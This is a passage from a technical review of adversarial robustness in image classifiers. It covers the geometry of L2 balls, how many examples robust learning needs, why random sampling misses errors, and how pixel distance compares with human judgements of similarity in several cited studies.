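where Γ(m + 1) is the factorial of m for whole numbers m. For d = 3,072 and the standard radius of 0.5, this is about 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰. The balls around all 50,000 training images together fill at most about 10⁻⁴³⁸⁶ of the cube.

That figure overstates the problem, because nearly every point in the cube is coloured static that no user will submit. A fairer measure is how much of the region around real photographs the balls cover.

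### Covering a surface with balls

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) assume that real inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface inside the d-dimensional input space. The number k counts the independent ways the inputs vary, such as pose and lighting, and is much smaller than d. A robust classifier must be right everywhere within a distance ε of the surface. This region is a tube with d dimensions, even though the surface has only k.

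Suppose the surface is a flat square or cube with sides of length s, and the examples form a regular grid on it. The points farthest from any example are the centres of the grid cells, at a distance of √k/2 times the grid spacing. For balls of radius ε to reach them, the spacing can be at most 2ε/√k, which takes about

(s√k / 2ε)^k

examples. Better arrangements than a grid need fewer, but the number still grows exponentially with k. It does not depend on d.

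Even when the balls around a grid of examples cover the whole surface, they leave most of the tube uncovered. A point in the tube lies at distance h from the surface, directly above a spot at distance a from the nearest example. The example's ball contains the point only if a² + h² ≤ ε². Most of the tube's volume is near its outer edge, for the same reason that most of a ball's volume is near its surface. There h is almost equal to ε, so the ball contains only points almost directly above the example. For a two-dimensional surface in d dimensions, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's upper bound on the covered share is π/d, which is 31% in 10 dimensions and 0.1% in 3,072.

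The table applies their formulas to a surface ten radii across in 3,072 dimensions.

| Dimensions of the surface (k) | Examples in the grid | Share of the tube covered, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 10¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20 | 10²⁷ | 10⁻²⁰ |

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the effect on two parallel square planes, 20 units across and 2 units apart, with one class on each. A grid of 450 training points was enough for balls of radius 1 to cover both planes. The test points were the centres of the grid squares. Networks trained on the worst points of these balls still failed under changes smaller than 1, and smaller changes were enough to cause errors as the number of surrounding dimensions grew. Using 6,498 training points helped, but a nearest-neighbour classifier with only 450 made no errors under the same attack. Its regions are Voronoi cells, which extend away from the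 surface into the parts of the tube that the balls miss. In this geometry, a method that guarantees the right answer only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as nearest neighbours, or about 1,000 times as many for k = 20.

These results concern what the balls can guarantee. In the proofs, the model's labels outside the balls can be arbitrary, but a trained network may label those points much more accurately.

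### How many photographs it would take

The distances between real photographs give an estimate of k. If images vary in k independent ways, the chance that a random image lies within r of a given one is roughly proportional to r^k, and the typical distance to the nearest of N images shrinks as N^(−1/k). Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured how this distance shrinks on CIFAR-10 and estimated k at about 28. Halving the distance would therefore take about 270 million (2²⁸) times as many images. They estimated that bringing the nearest neighbour to a distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images.

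The same rule implies that a typical test image is now about 9 away from the nearest of the 50,000 training images. Balls of radius 0.5 meet only if their centres are at most 1 apart, so the ball around a typical test image touches no training ball. Yet the adversarially trained network that Paiton and colleagues attacked still classified 65.4% of test images correctly under attacks at a distance of 0.5. Networks evidently keep much of their robustness far outside the balls they train on, although nothing in the training objective requires it.

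Networks that give a constant label in the balls around training images do not always classify well outside them. Prach and Lampert trained a fully connected network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 until it had certificates at radius 1 for almost all CIFAR-10 training images. Its certified accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius. Lack of capacity did not limit its test score, since the network had enough to give a constant answer in almost every training ball.

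Prach and Lampert also prove that robust learning can require exponentially many examples even when ordinary learning is easy. In their construction, each input has d − 1 large coordinates, which are +1 or −1 at random, and one tiny coordinate. A hidden rule assigns a label to every combination of the large coordinates, and the sign of the tiny coordinate always equals the label. A classifier that uses the tiny coordinate is always right without an attack, but an attacker can erase that coordinate with a tiny change. A classifier that uses the hidden rule resists any change smaller than 1. But learning the rule requires examples of the combinations, because the label of one combination gives no information about the label of any other.

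With 50,000 examples, 23 dimensions are enough to keep every learning method's robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over all possible rules. There are then about 4.2 million combinations, and the examples reveal at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, a learner can only guess once the tiny coordinate is gone. Photographs surely follow more orderly rules than these, so the theorem shows only that learning methods can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists.

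CIFAR-10 resembles the construction in one respect, since ordinary classifiers can evidently use signals in it that are too faint for a robust classifier to rely on. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 components, ordered from most to least variation. The last 2,560 hold about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network that saw only these weak components reached 85% test accuracy. When they kept only the 16 strongest components and the weak ones, ordinary accuracy was 86%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 was 35%, compared with 62% when they kept all components.

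Prach and Lampert suggest that the spacing of the images may also explain why each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. With k = 28, each doubling brings the nearest neighbour about 2.4% closer. They offer this explanation as an intuition and say they do not know the cause.

### Why random sampling misses the bad points

Testing random points in a ball can miss the points where the label changes. A random step changes a linear score only about 1/√d as much as the worst step of the same length, or about 1/55 as much in 3,072 dimensions. This is because the random step's length is spread over d perpendicular directions, and only one of them affects the score.

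*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) turns this into a bound for linear classifiers. Under that bound, a random step in 3,072 dimensions must be at least 17 times as long as the shortest successful attack to change the answer even 1% of the time. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) finds the same √d scaling for several kinds of noise when the linear classifier's weights are random.

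*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the comparison to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries do not curve too sharply. It also considers an attacker who can search only a random subset of directions. For a linear score, the attacker's best step within m random directions has about √(m/d) times the effect of the best step overall. With 100 directions out of 3,072, that is 18%, ten times the 1.8% for a single random direction.

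Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, bound the chance that a random point in a ball reveals a nearby boundary. If a flat boundary passes at distance ε from an input, a random point from the ball of radius δ lies beyond it with a probability of at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

One experiment compared random noise with attacks on networks that each separate two CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each image on which it succeeded, 2,000 random changes were drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the length of the smallest attack found. The table shows the bound for one draw beside the share of these images on which at least one of the 2,000 draws succeeded (the median over the pairs of classes).

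| Radius of the ball, relative to the attack | Bound for one draw, flat boundary | Images misclassified in 2,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10⁻¹⁹² | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 10⁻⁷ | 40.57% |

Random changes succeeded far more often than they would if the boundary were flat. This may be because the real boundaries curve around the images, or because the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error. Even so, random changes twice as long as a successful attack almost never succeeded. On ImageNet, which has 49 times as many numbers per image, random changes ten times the attack's length succeeded on only 2.5% of the attackable images for one network and 1.4% for another.

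Finding the same label at thousands of random points in the ball is therefore almost no evidence that a model's answer is constant throughout it. Sutton and colleagues also found that training CIFAR-10 networks on large random noise lowered their accuracy considerably without making them much harder to attack. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because it certifies the base classifier's vote under noise, not the base classifier itself, so its samples do not have to hit the worst point.

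For the same geometric reason, having people label random points from a ball gives only weak evidence that the true label is constant throughout it. These people see the original picture with faint noise added. They are very unlikely to see a change concentrated in one place, such as an extra stroke on a digit, even if the ball contains images with that change.

### Rare errors that are close to everything

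Nobody can list all the photographs that share a true label. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed a problem in which the true label is known exactly. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and its label is the sphere it is on.

A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere. A gradient search then looked for errors by moving only along the sphere, so the true label stayed the same. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The geometry of the sphere implies that even the nearest of the 50 million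 training points is about 1.2 from a typical new point, nearly seven times the average distance to the errors found.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that very rare errors on a high-dimensional sphere must be close to most points. For an error set of a given size, the average distance to it is greatest when the errors form a single cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, almost all of the sphere is close to the equator, because a typical coordinate of a random point is only about 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere therefore has its edge only about 0.10 above the equator. In general, if a model has accuracy p on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of the order of

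Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

For n = 500, this limit on the distance is about 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million. Doubling the distance from 0.10 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of various sizes and measured distances close to this limit.

Errors on the spheres can be avoided, however. A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect solution from 50 million points. Its boundary is Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It separates the spheres perfectly if all 500 coefficients αᵢ are between 0.59 and 1. After training on only a million points, well over half of the coefficients were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A random point mixes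 all the coordinates, so the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out in the sum. An attack can still find errors by moving the point along the axes with the worst coefficients.

The theorem does not explain why ordinary networks fail on photographs or digits. MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others, unlike points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of MNIST digits but is on average 6.59 away from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Its errors could therefore have been farther away without the network being more accurate.

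### A limit on every classifier

A similar argument about volume applies to the set of all possible images. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. At most one class can contain more than half, so every other nonempty class is interesting.

Their theorem covers any classifier of n-by-n images with h colour channels and b bits per value. For any c > 0, fewer than 2e^(−c²/2) of the images in an interesting class keep their label under every change of L2 size up to

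c + 2n√h / 2^b

The proof uses the fact that a set filling at most half of a high-dimensional cube has most of its volume close to its boundary. The last term accounts for rounding, since digital images have finitely many brightness levels.

For CIFAR-10 images, n is 32, h is 3 and b is 8, so the rounding term is 0.43. Setting c to 3.26 makes 2e^(−c²/2) equal to 1%, so in every interesting class, more than 99% of the images are within about 3.7 of an image with a different label. By comparison, two random images in the cube are typically 22.6 apart. Since 3.7 is more than seven times the standard radius of 0.5, the theorem does not rule out near-perfect robust accuracy on the usual benchmark.

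The theorem makes no assumption about how the classifier works, so it also applies to the true label. Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who sees each picture on a monitor and gives it one label or none. If at least half of all pictures look like static and get no label, the labelled pictures together form an interesting class. For more than 99% of labelled pictures, the ball of radius 3.7 then contains a picture that the person would leave unlabelled, so the ball is not label-consistent.

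The theorem's weakness is that its "most" gives every possible picture equal weight, and photographs are a negligible share of the pictures that people would label "cat". The rest might be mostly static with a barely recognisable cat that a small change could easily hide. The theorem would still hold if every photograph of a cat were at the centre of a large label-consistent ball. Dai and Gifford note that an earlier bound by Fawzi and colleagues concerns natural images, but it depends on a mathematical model of how those images arise.

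### How far a network's classes extend

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that adversarial examples exist because networks assign far too much of the input space to each class. They study the set of all images for which a network gives a particular class a probability above 0.9.

To sample this set, they start from a picture of random noise and follow the gradient that increases the probability of the chosen label. They reset any pixel value that leaves the range from 0 to 1, and stop when the probability exceeds 0.9. Repeating this from many noise pictures gives a sample whose dimension they estimate in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λⱼ of the sample along its main axes:

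(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

It equals 10 if the sample varies equally along ten axes and not at all along the others. The nearest-neighbour estimate uses the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. This ratio tends to be closer to 1 in higher dimensions. With too few samples the estimate is too low, so the values for networks are lower bounds.

| CIFAR-10 pictures | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
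|---|---|---|
| Assigned to a class by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Assigned to a class by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Natural images of a class | about 10 | about 20 |

The paper's main contrast, 3,060 dimensions against 20, takes one number from each column. The gap is large on either measure, but the comparison is between different kinds of set. For the network, Salvatore and colleagues sample from all pictures it would confidently label "cat". For people, they use only photographs of cats, not every picture people would call a cat. A cat photograph with faint static is still a cat to a person. If the true label is constant in even a tiny ball around one photograph, the full set of pictures people would call cats also has 3,072 dimensions.

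To connect dimension with robustness, Salvatore and colleagues model a class as a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The picture and the centre of the ellipsoid are independent random points in the cube, so the squared difference between them averages 1/6 in each direction. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, the whole difference counts. In the other d directions, the typical difference is √(d/6), and only the part beyond R counts.

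For D = 3,072 and R = 16, the formula gives a squared distance of about 509 when d = 20, or a distance of 22.6. When d = 3,060, it gives about 45, or a distance of 6.7. Higher dimension brings the class closer, but 6.7 is still more than ten times the standard radius of 0.5. The size of the set also matters, since a ball of radius 0.5 has all 3,072 dimensions but fills only 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰ of the cube.

Salvatore and colleagues then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70% in the L∞ ball of 8 brightness steps. More robust networks had sets of lower dimension, and those sets were farther from random noise. The average squared distance fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets to nearly zero for the highest. For the one class they tested, the distances were similar when they started from photographs of other classes instead of noise. Dimension and robustness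 were related in the same way on ImageNet, where an ordinary network's sets had a participation ratio of at least 130,000 out of 150,528.

Most of the sampled pictures looked like noise. Recognisable animals appeared only for the most robust networks, and only in the classes with the lowest dimension. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, for example, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and their participation ratios were between 80 and 140. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced only noise.

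The correlation is good evidence that robust networks are less likely to assign confident labels to noise, but it does not show that lower dimension causes robustness. None of the 18 networks was trained to lower the dimension, so adversarial training could have produced both effects separately. The fixed threshold may also contribute. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, whereas ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A 90% threshold is therefore stricter for a robust network, and the search has to move farther from the initial noise to reach it. An ordinary network reaches the threshold after a very small move, so its sample keeps much of the high dimension of the initial noise. A direct test would lower the dimension by some method other than adversarial training and measure whether robust accuracy rises.

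## Where L2 distance and human similarity judgements disagree

People do not judge similarity by L2 distance. Two pictures that look the same can be far apart in L2 distance, and two that look different can be close together. Two altered copies can also be equally far from the original, even though one looks untouched and the other looks ruined.

### Worked distances on a small image

If a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels long, moves one column to the right on a black image of 28 by 28 pixels, 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white. Each changes by 1, so the L2 distance is √40, or about 6.3, although a person would hardly notice the move. Erasing the line changes only 20 pixels, which gives a distance of √20, or about 4.5, so the blank image is closer to the original than the image with the shifted line. Moving the line ten columns also gives 6.3, because the old and new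 positions share no pixels in either case.

Suppose a 3 is drawn in straight strokes one pixel wide, like a digit on a calculator. Erasing the ten pixels of the upper right stroke and drawing ten at the upper left turns it into a 5. This changes 20 pixels by at most 1 each, so the L2 distance is at most 4.5. The two right-hand strokes contain 20 pixels, so moving the whole 3 one column sideways changes at least 40 pixels and gives a distance of at least 6.3. Any L2 ball around the original 3 that includes the shifted 3 therefore also includes the 5.

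Changes with the same L2 distance can also look very different. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a distance of √(784 × 0.01), or 2.8. Changing eight black pixels to white gives √8, also about 2.8, and eight pixels are enough to turn a thin 1 into a 7 by adding a top bar.

| Change to a 28 × 28 image | L2 distance | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Move a 20-pixel line by one column | 6.3 | Nearly the same picture |
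| Erase the line | 4.5 | No line |
| Rewrite 20 pixels of a thin 3 | at most 4.5 | A 5 |
| Brighten every pixel by 0.1 | 2.8 | A slightly paler picture |
| Add or subtract 0.1 at random, on a grey background | 2.8 | Grain |
| Turn eight pixels white beside a thin 1 | 2.8 | A 7 |

Real MNIST digits have thicker strokes with soft edges, so their distances differ from those in the table. All the changes in the table are larger than 2.0, the radius at which Dai and colleagues found no unavoidable errors on the MNIST training set.

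### What squared error leaves out

Engineers who compress and transmit pictures have long used mean squared error, the average squared difference per pixel. It ranks altered copies of a picture in the same order as L2 distance. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, show that this ranking can be a poor match for what people see.

In one comparison, six alterations to a photograph of Einstein gave nearly equal mean squared errors, between 306 and 313, with brightness measured from 0 to 255. That is a root-mean-square change of about 17.6 brightness steps. The copies with altered brightness or contrast still looked good, while noise, blur and heavy compression visibly damaged the others. Small shifts, rotations and a slight zoom caused almost no visible loss of quality but gave much larger errors, from 577 to 873. In L2 distance, these copies were 1.4 to 1.7 times as far from the original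 as the blurred one.

Wang and Bovik trace the mismatch to four assumptions behind squared error, and illustrate the failure of each.

- **The arrangement of pixels does not matter.** Reordering the pixels of two images in the same way leaves the error between them unchanged. Wang and Bovik sorted a photograph's pixels by brightness and reordered a noisy copy in the same way. The noise was much more visible after the reordering.
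- **The picture under the change does not matter.** They added one pattern of errors to two photographs, and it damaged one far more than the other.
- **The direction of each change does not matter.** Adding 20 brightness steps to every pixel gives an error of 400, and so does adding or subtracting 20 at random. The first copy is only brighter, but the second is full of grain.
- **All pixels matter equally.** Evenly spread noise looked severe on a face and other smooth areas, but was almost invisible in areas with texture.

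L2 distance weights differences in every part of an image equally. According to *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025), people may be unable to tell two images apart if the only differences are in regions they do not attend to.

Squared error remains popular because it is simple, has no settings to choose and is easy to minimise. It also stays the same under any rotation or reflection of the space of images, a symmetry that Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing both rely on. Reordering the pixels of both images in the same way is a combination of such reflections, so squared error ignores how pixels are arranged. A distance that took the arrangement into account would lose some of this mathematical convenience.

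Images with the same squared error relative to an original lie on the surface of a ball around it. Wang and Bovik searched this surface for the best and worst images according to SSIM, an index that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Starting from one random change to the original, they found images of very different quality at the same distance from it.

SSIM scores can also differ from human judgements of similarity. The shifted, rotated and zoomed copies of the Einstein image scored lower than the blurred and noisy ones. Learned perceptual metrics can also differ from human judgements and from each other. In *JLD* (2026), ten people judged 40 cases chosen because such metrics gave conflicting results, and an established metric matched the majority in only 14 of 26 decisions.

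### Judgements that depend on order and context

A better formula might fix some of these failures, but certain human judgements conflict with any fixed metric. In every metric, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, but Tversky (1977) found in *Features of Similarity* that people's similarity judgements are often asymmetric.

Tversky paired 21 prominent countries with less prominent ones. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two other groups of 77 people rated how similar the first country in each pair was to the second, with the order reversed between the groups. Average ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

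An experiment with letters found the same asymmetry without asking anyone to rate similarity. Thirty-two people watched pairs of letters flash on a noisy screen and reported whether they were identical. One letter in each pair was a standard that the viewer knew in advance. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all the strokes of the other letter and more, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the standard was the simpler letter.

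Judgements also changed with the other items on display. Tversky asked people which of three drawn faces was most similar to a neutral face. When the choices were one frowning face and two smiling ones, 44% chose the frowning face and 42% chose one of the smiling faces. Tversky then replaced the less popular smiling face with a second frowning one. This time, 12% chose the original frowning face and 80% chose the remaining smiling face. Under a fixed metric, each face has only one distance from the neutral face, which cannot explain why the order reversed.

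Tversky proposed describing each object by a set of features instead of a point in space. If A and B are the features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

θ f(A and B) − α f(A but not B) − β f(B but not A)

where f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. For example, count each stroke as one feature, so that E has four and F has three, all of which E shares. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and that of E to F is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. The difference arises because people are assumed to give more weight to the features of the object they are asked about.

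For images made only of black and white pixels, squared L2 distance is a special case of this formula, with the sign reversed. If the features are the white pixels, the squared distance is the number of pixels that are white in only one of the two images. This corresponds to θ = 0 and α = β = 1, so the white pixels that the images share have no effect on the result.

Some of the asymmetry may come from language. *Similar, and similar concepts* reports five experiments in which the same effect appeared for 20 words that seem symmetrical, including "equal" and "identical". So people can treat the two orders of a sentence differently even when the relation is symmetric. This weakens the evidence from countries but does not explain the confusions between letters or the reversal with faces.

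*Respects for Similarity* quotes an earlier argument by Murphy and Medin that there is no single answer to how similar two objects are, because the weights of features vary with context and task. Tversky is more moderate about symmetry, accepting that it holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. The ball also requires only that small changes don't change the label, rather than a full theory of similarity. People could agree on that while disagreeing about whether Austria is more like Sweden or Hungary.

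### A space built from judgements

The psychologist Roger Shepard defended the geometric view, but with a space built from people's judgements instead of pixels. His method, multidimensional scaling, takes ratings of similarity, or how often people confuse each pair of items, and places the items as points so that more similar pairs are closer together. In 1987 Shepard proposed a universal law that the tendency to extend a property from one item to another falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them in such a space. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* lists supporting evidence from speech sounds, sizes of circles and colours, and the colour evidence comes from both people and pigeons.

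Shepard derived the law from a problem much like the one the ball is meant to solve, in which a learner sees one example with some property and must decide which other items share it. As Shepard and Kannappan (1990) explain, the learner assumes the example lies in a "consequential" region whose location, size and shape are unknown.

In one dimension, the region is an interval of unknown length s. If all positions that include the example are equally likely, an interval of length s also includes a point at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, provided d is less than s. For s = 2 and d = 0.5, the probability is 75%. The learner then averages over the possible lengths. If their probability density is s·e^(−s), the average is exactly exponential:

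∫ (1 − d/s) s e^(−s) ds = e^(−d), with s running from d to infinity

Treating the region as an L2 ball requires stronger assumptions than Shepard's learner makes. The region must be round, centred on the example and fixed in radius. Confidence in the label then stays complete up to the edge, whereas Shepard's learner becomes steadily less confident with distance from the example.

The region need not be round even in a psychological space. Hong (2024), in *Universal law of generalization (1)*, notes that Shepard used straight-line distance for attributes people perceive as a whole, and the sum of the differences for attributes they perceive separately.

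Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs, using 120 pictures each of animals, fruits and vegetables, and 605,019 judgements. Some people rated how similar two pictures were. Others learned that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme and rated how likely the animal in the other was to have it. Marjieh and colleagues placed the pictures in a four-dimensional space, where an exponential curve fitted the judgements with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise in the ratings.

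These results support the idea that geometry can describe similarity, but they do not resolve Tversky's point about symmetry, because Marjieh and colleagues combined the two directions of each judgement into one symmetric score before placing the pictures. The results also do not support L2 distance between pixels as a measure of similarity. The four dimensions come from judgements of different photographs, and the method cannot place a slightly altered copy that nobody has judged.

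### Pictures that people cannot tell apart

An example's neighbourhood could also be defined without measuring similarity, as all the pictures that a person cannot tell apart from it. Kamberov develops this idea mathematically, without a new experiment, and shows that such neighbourhoods behave differently from L2 balls.

Under Weber's law, people notice a change in brightness only when it exceeds a fixed proportion of the starting level. If that proportion is 2%, people cannot tell a light of 100 units from one between about 98 and 102, or a light of 10 units from one between about 9.8 and 10.2. An L2 ball of fixed radius would instead allow the same change at both levels.

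Two inputs can also look different even though each looks the same as a third. With the same 2% threshold, a brightness of 100 looks the same as 101.5, and 101.5 looks the same as 103, but 100 and 103 look different. A chain of such small steps connects any two brightness levels, so a classifier that labels some levels "dim" and others "bright" must give different labels to two levels that look the same. Kamberov concludes that no classifier can avoid this error when such chains connect all the inputs.

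A 3 can change gradually into a 5. A small L2 ball around a clear 3 can have a constant label, but no fixed radius guarantees this near the point where the label changes. The same is true of other ambiguous inputs.

### Tests with people

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ask separately whether a small pixel distance is necessary for two pictures to look alike and whether it is sufficient. It is necessary if all pictures that look alike are close together, and sufficient if all pictures that are close together look alike.

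Two images can look similar to people without being close in L2 distance, as shifts and rotations show. Sharif and colleagues give two examples from earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues, in which slightly shifting and rotating pictures of a dog and a horse made a network misclassify them. The altered pictures were at least 15.83 from the originals in L2 distance, more than 30 times the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5.

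To test whether a small distance is enough for two pictures to look similar to people, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 pictures. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered to fool a network while still looking normal, and a third saw pictures altered to fool people as well. For the L2 test, both kinds of altered picture were at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from the original. Sharif and colleagues started one search from a picture with high structural similarity (SSIM) to the original and the other from a picture with low SSIM, then adjusted each until it fooled the network.

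| Pictures and limit on the change | Correct labels, unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| MNIST, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |

The digits were the clearest case. A member of the team edited them by hand, changing about 35 pixels on average, which is an L2 distance of at most about 5.9. People labelled only 3% of them correctly, but their confidence still averaged 4.19 out of 5, so they evidently saw different digits. For photographs at an L2 distance of 6, confidence fell from 4.31 to 2.97, so many of the errors may have been guesses about spoiled pictures.

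The L∞ test suggests that people's accuracy inside the L2 ball can fall below 57%. On CIFAR-10, changing every number in a picture by at most 0.1 gives a change with an L2 length of at most 5.5. All the pictures in the L∞ test were therefore inside L2 balls of radius 6, yet people labelled only 36% of the most misleading ones correctly. The two tests used different random photographs and different people, but the gap is large.

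Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, compared people's rankings with L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. Twenty people looked at up to 20 altered versions of each of ten pictures of traffic signs and everyday objects, and chose the five closest to the original. A person's choices differed from the group's average by 0.73 of a choice on average, while the five closest by L1 distance differed from it by 1.18.

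The distance did worse than a typical person but much better than chance, since five random picks from 20 would differ from the average by 3.75. The study did not test L2 distance, and its result may not hold for other kinds of change because all the altered versions of a picture came from the same search.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, give the clearest evidence that the direction of a change matters as well as its length. They used neural networks to alter ImageNet pictures by L2 distances of up to 30. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, and the greatest possible distance is 388. The researchers then recruited 119 people online to label the altered pictures. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

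Gaziv and colleagues found that random changes at an L2 distance of 30 did not disrupt people's labels, and changes that fooled an ordinary network had very little effect. But when they made the changes using a network adversarially trained at a radius of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Changes made with this network could also steer people towards a chosen category. At a distance of 30, people picked the intended one of the other eight categories 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture from the intended category had no such effect at these distances.

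The 60% is stronger evidence than the 90%. Viewers had to choose one of nine categories even if the picture only confused them, so some of the 90% may be guesses. But guessing would not lead most people to the intended category. The short viewing time does not seem to explain the effect, which changed little between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that every picture has such a neighbour in every category. Their method can miss changes that would affect people, because the network only approximates human vision.

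*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found that attacks with the same limit on pixel changes differ greatly in how visible they are. Ten people each saw 40 altered pictures, ten from each of four attacks, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. This measures whether people notice a change, which is a stricter test of similarity than whether they would label the picture differently.

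### The case for a small ball

The changes that altered people's labels were much larger than the radii in common use. The distance of 6 in the CIFAR-10 test is 12 times the standard radius of 0.5, and the distance of 30 in the ImageNet test is 10 times the reference radius of 3.0 that Scionis and colleagues use. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits.

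A small ball also allows little visible change. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture is hard to see. Concentrated in one pixel, it could shift that pixel's red, green and blue values by about 74 steps each on the 0–255 scale. This might be visible as a speck but would rarely make a frog look like a ship. On ImageNet, a change of 3.0 can turn three of an image's 50,176 pixels from black to white.

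The best defence of L2 distance is that small changes are usually invisible, and even the visible ones rarely change what a picture shows. If the label is constant throughout a small ball, a model that changes its answer there has made a mistake, however poorly L2 distance describes similarity in general. Giving the right answer throughout the ball is therefore a minimum requirement for any model, but it does not show that the model tolerates other harmless changes. Sharif and colleagues note that defences built for pixel distances fail against small shifts and rotations.

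Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that this minimum has drawn attention away from the wider goal. He would count any change that makes the model wrong without changing the true label, whether or not people can see it. That definition includes the shifted line and the rotated horse, but it requires a true label for every altered picture, which the L2 ball does not require. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes pixel distances as widely used, but calls their relationship to human perception "not straightforward".

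Experiments are needed to find how small the ball must be. Sharif and colleagues tested only one L2 distance, so their results do not show where people's labels begin to change. Gaziv and colleagues tested a range of distances and found that people named the intended category more than 10% of the time once the distance reached about 9, three times the reference radius.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) sets out a protocol for measuring this more carefully. Several people label each picture, with "cannot tell" as an option, and nobody sees the same photograph at two strengths of change. A control group of pictures has random noise of the same L2 length, to separate the effect of a deliberate change from that of general damage. The paper releases the protocol, but its own figures are substitutes for human data.

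## When the true label changes inside the ball

A model that gives one answer throughout a ball is wrong about any image there that people would label differently. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) named this failure excessive invariance. An input x* is an invariance-based adversarial example for x if people give the two inputs different labels but the network's output is the same for both. "Output" can mean the final label, the full list of scores or the numbers in an earlier layer. The definition doesn't limit the distance between x and x*.

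To find such inputs, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It turns an ImageNet picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture has pixel values. Of these, 1,000 are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the predicted class. The researchers combined the scores of one picture with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the scores of the first. The network's error rate on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of the standard ResNet-18. A gradient search had nearly the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152.

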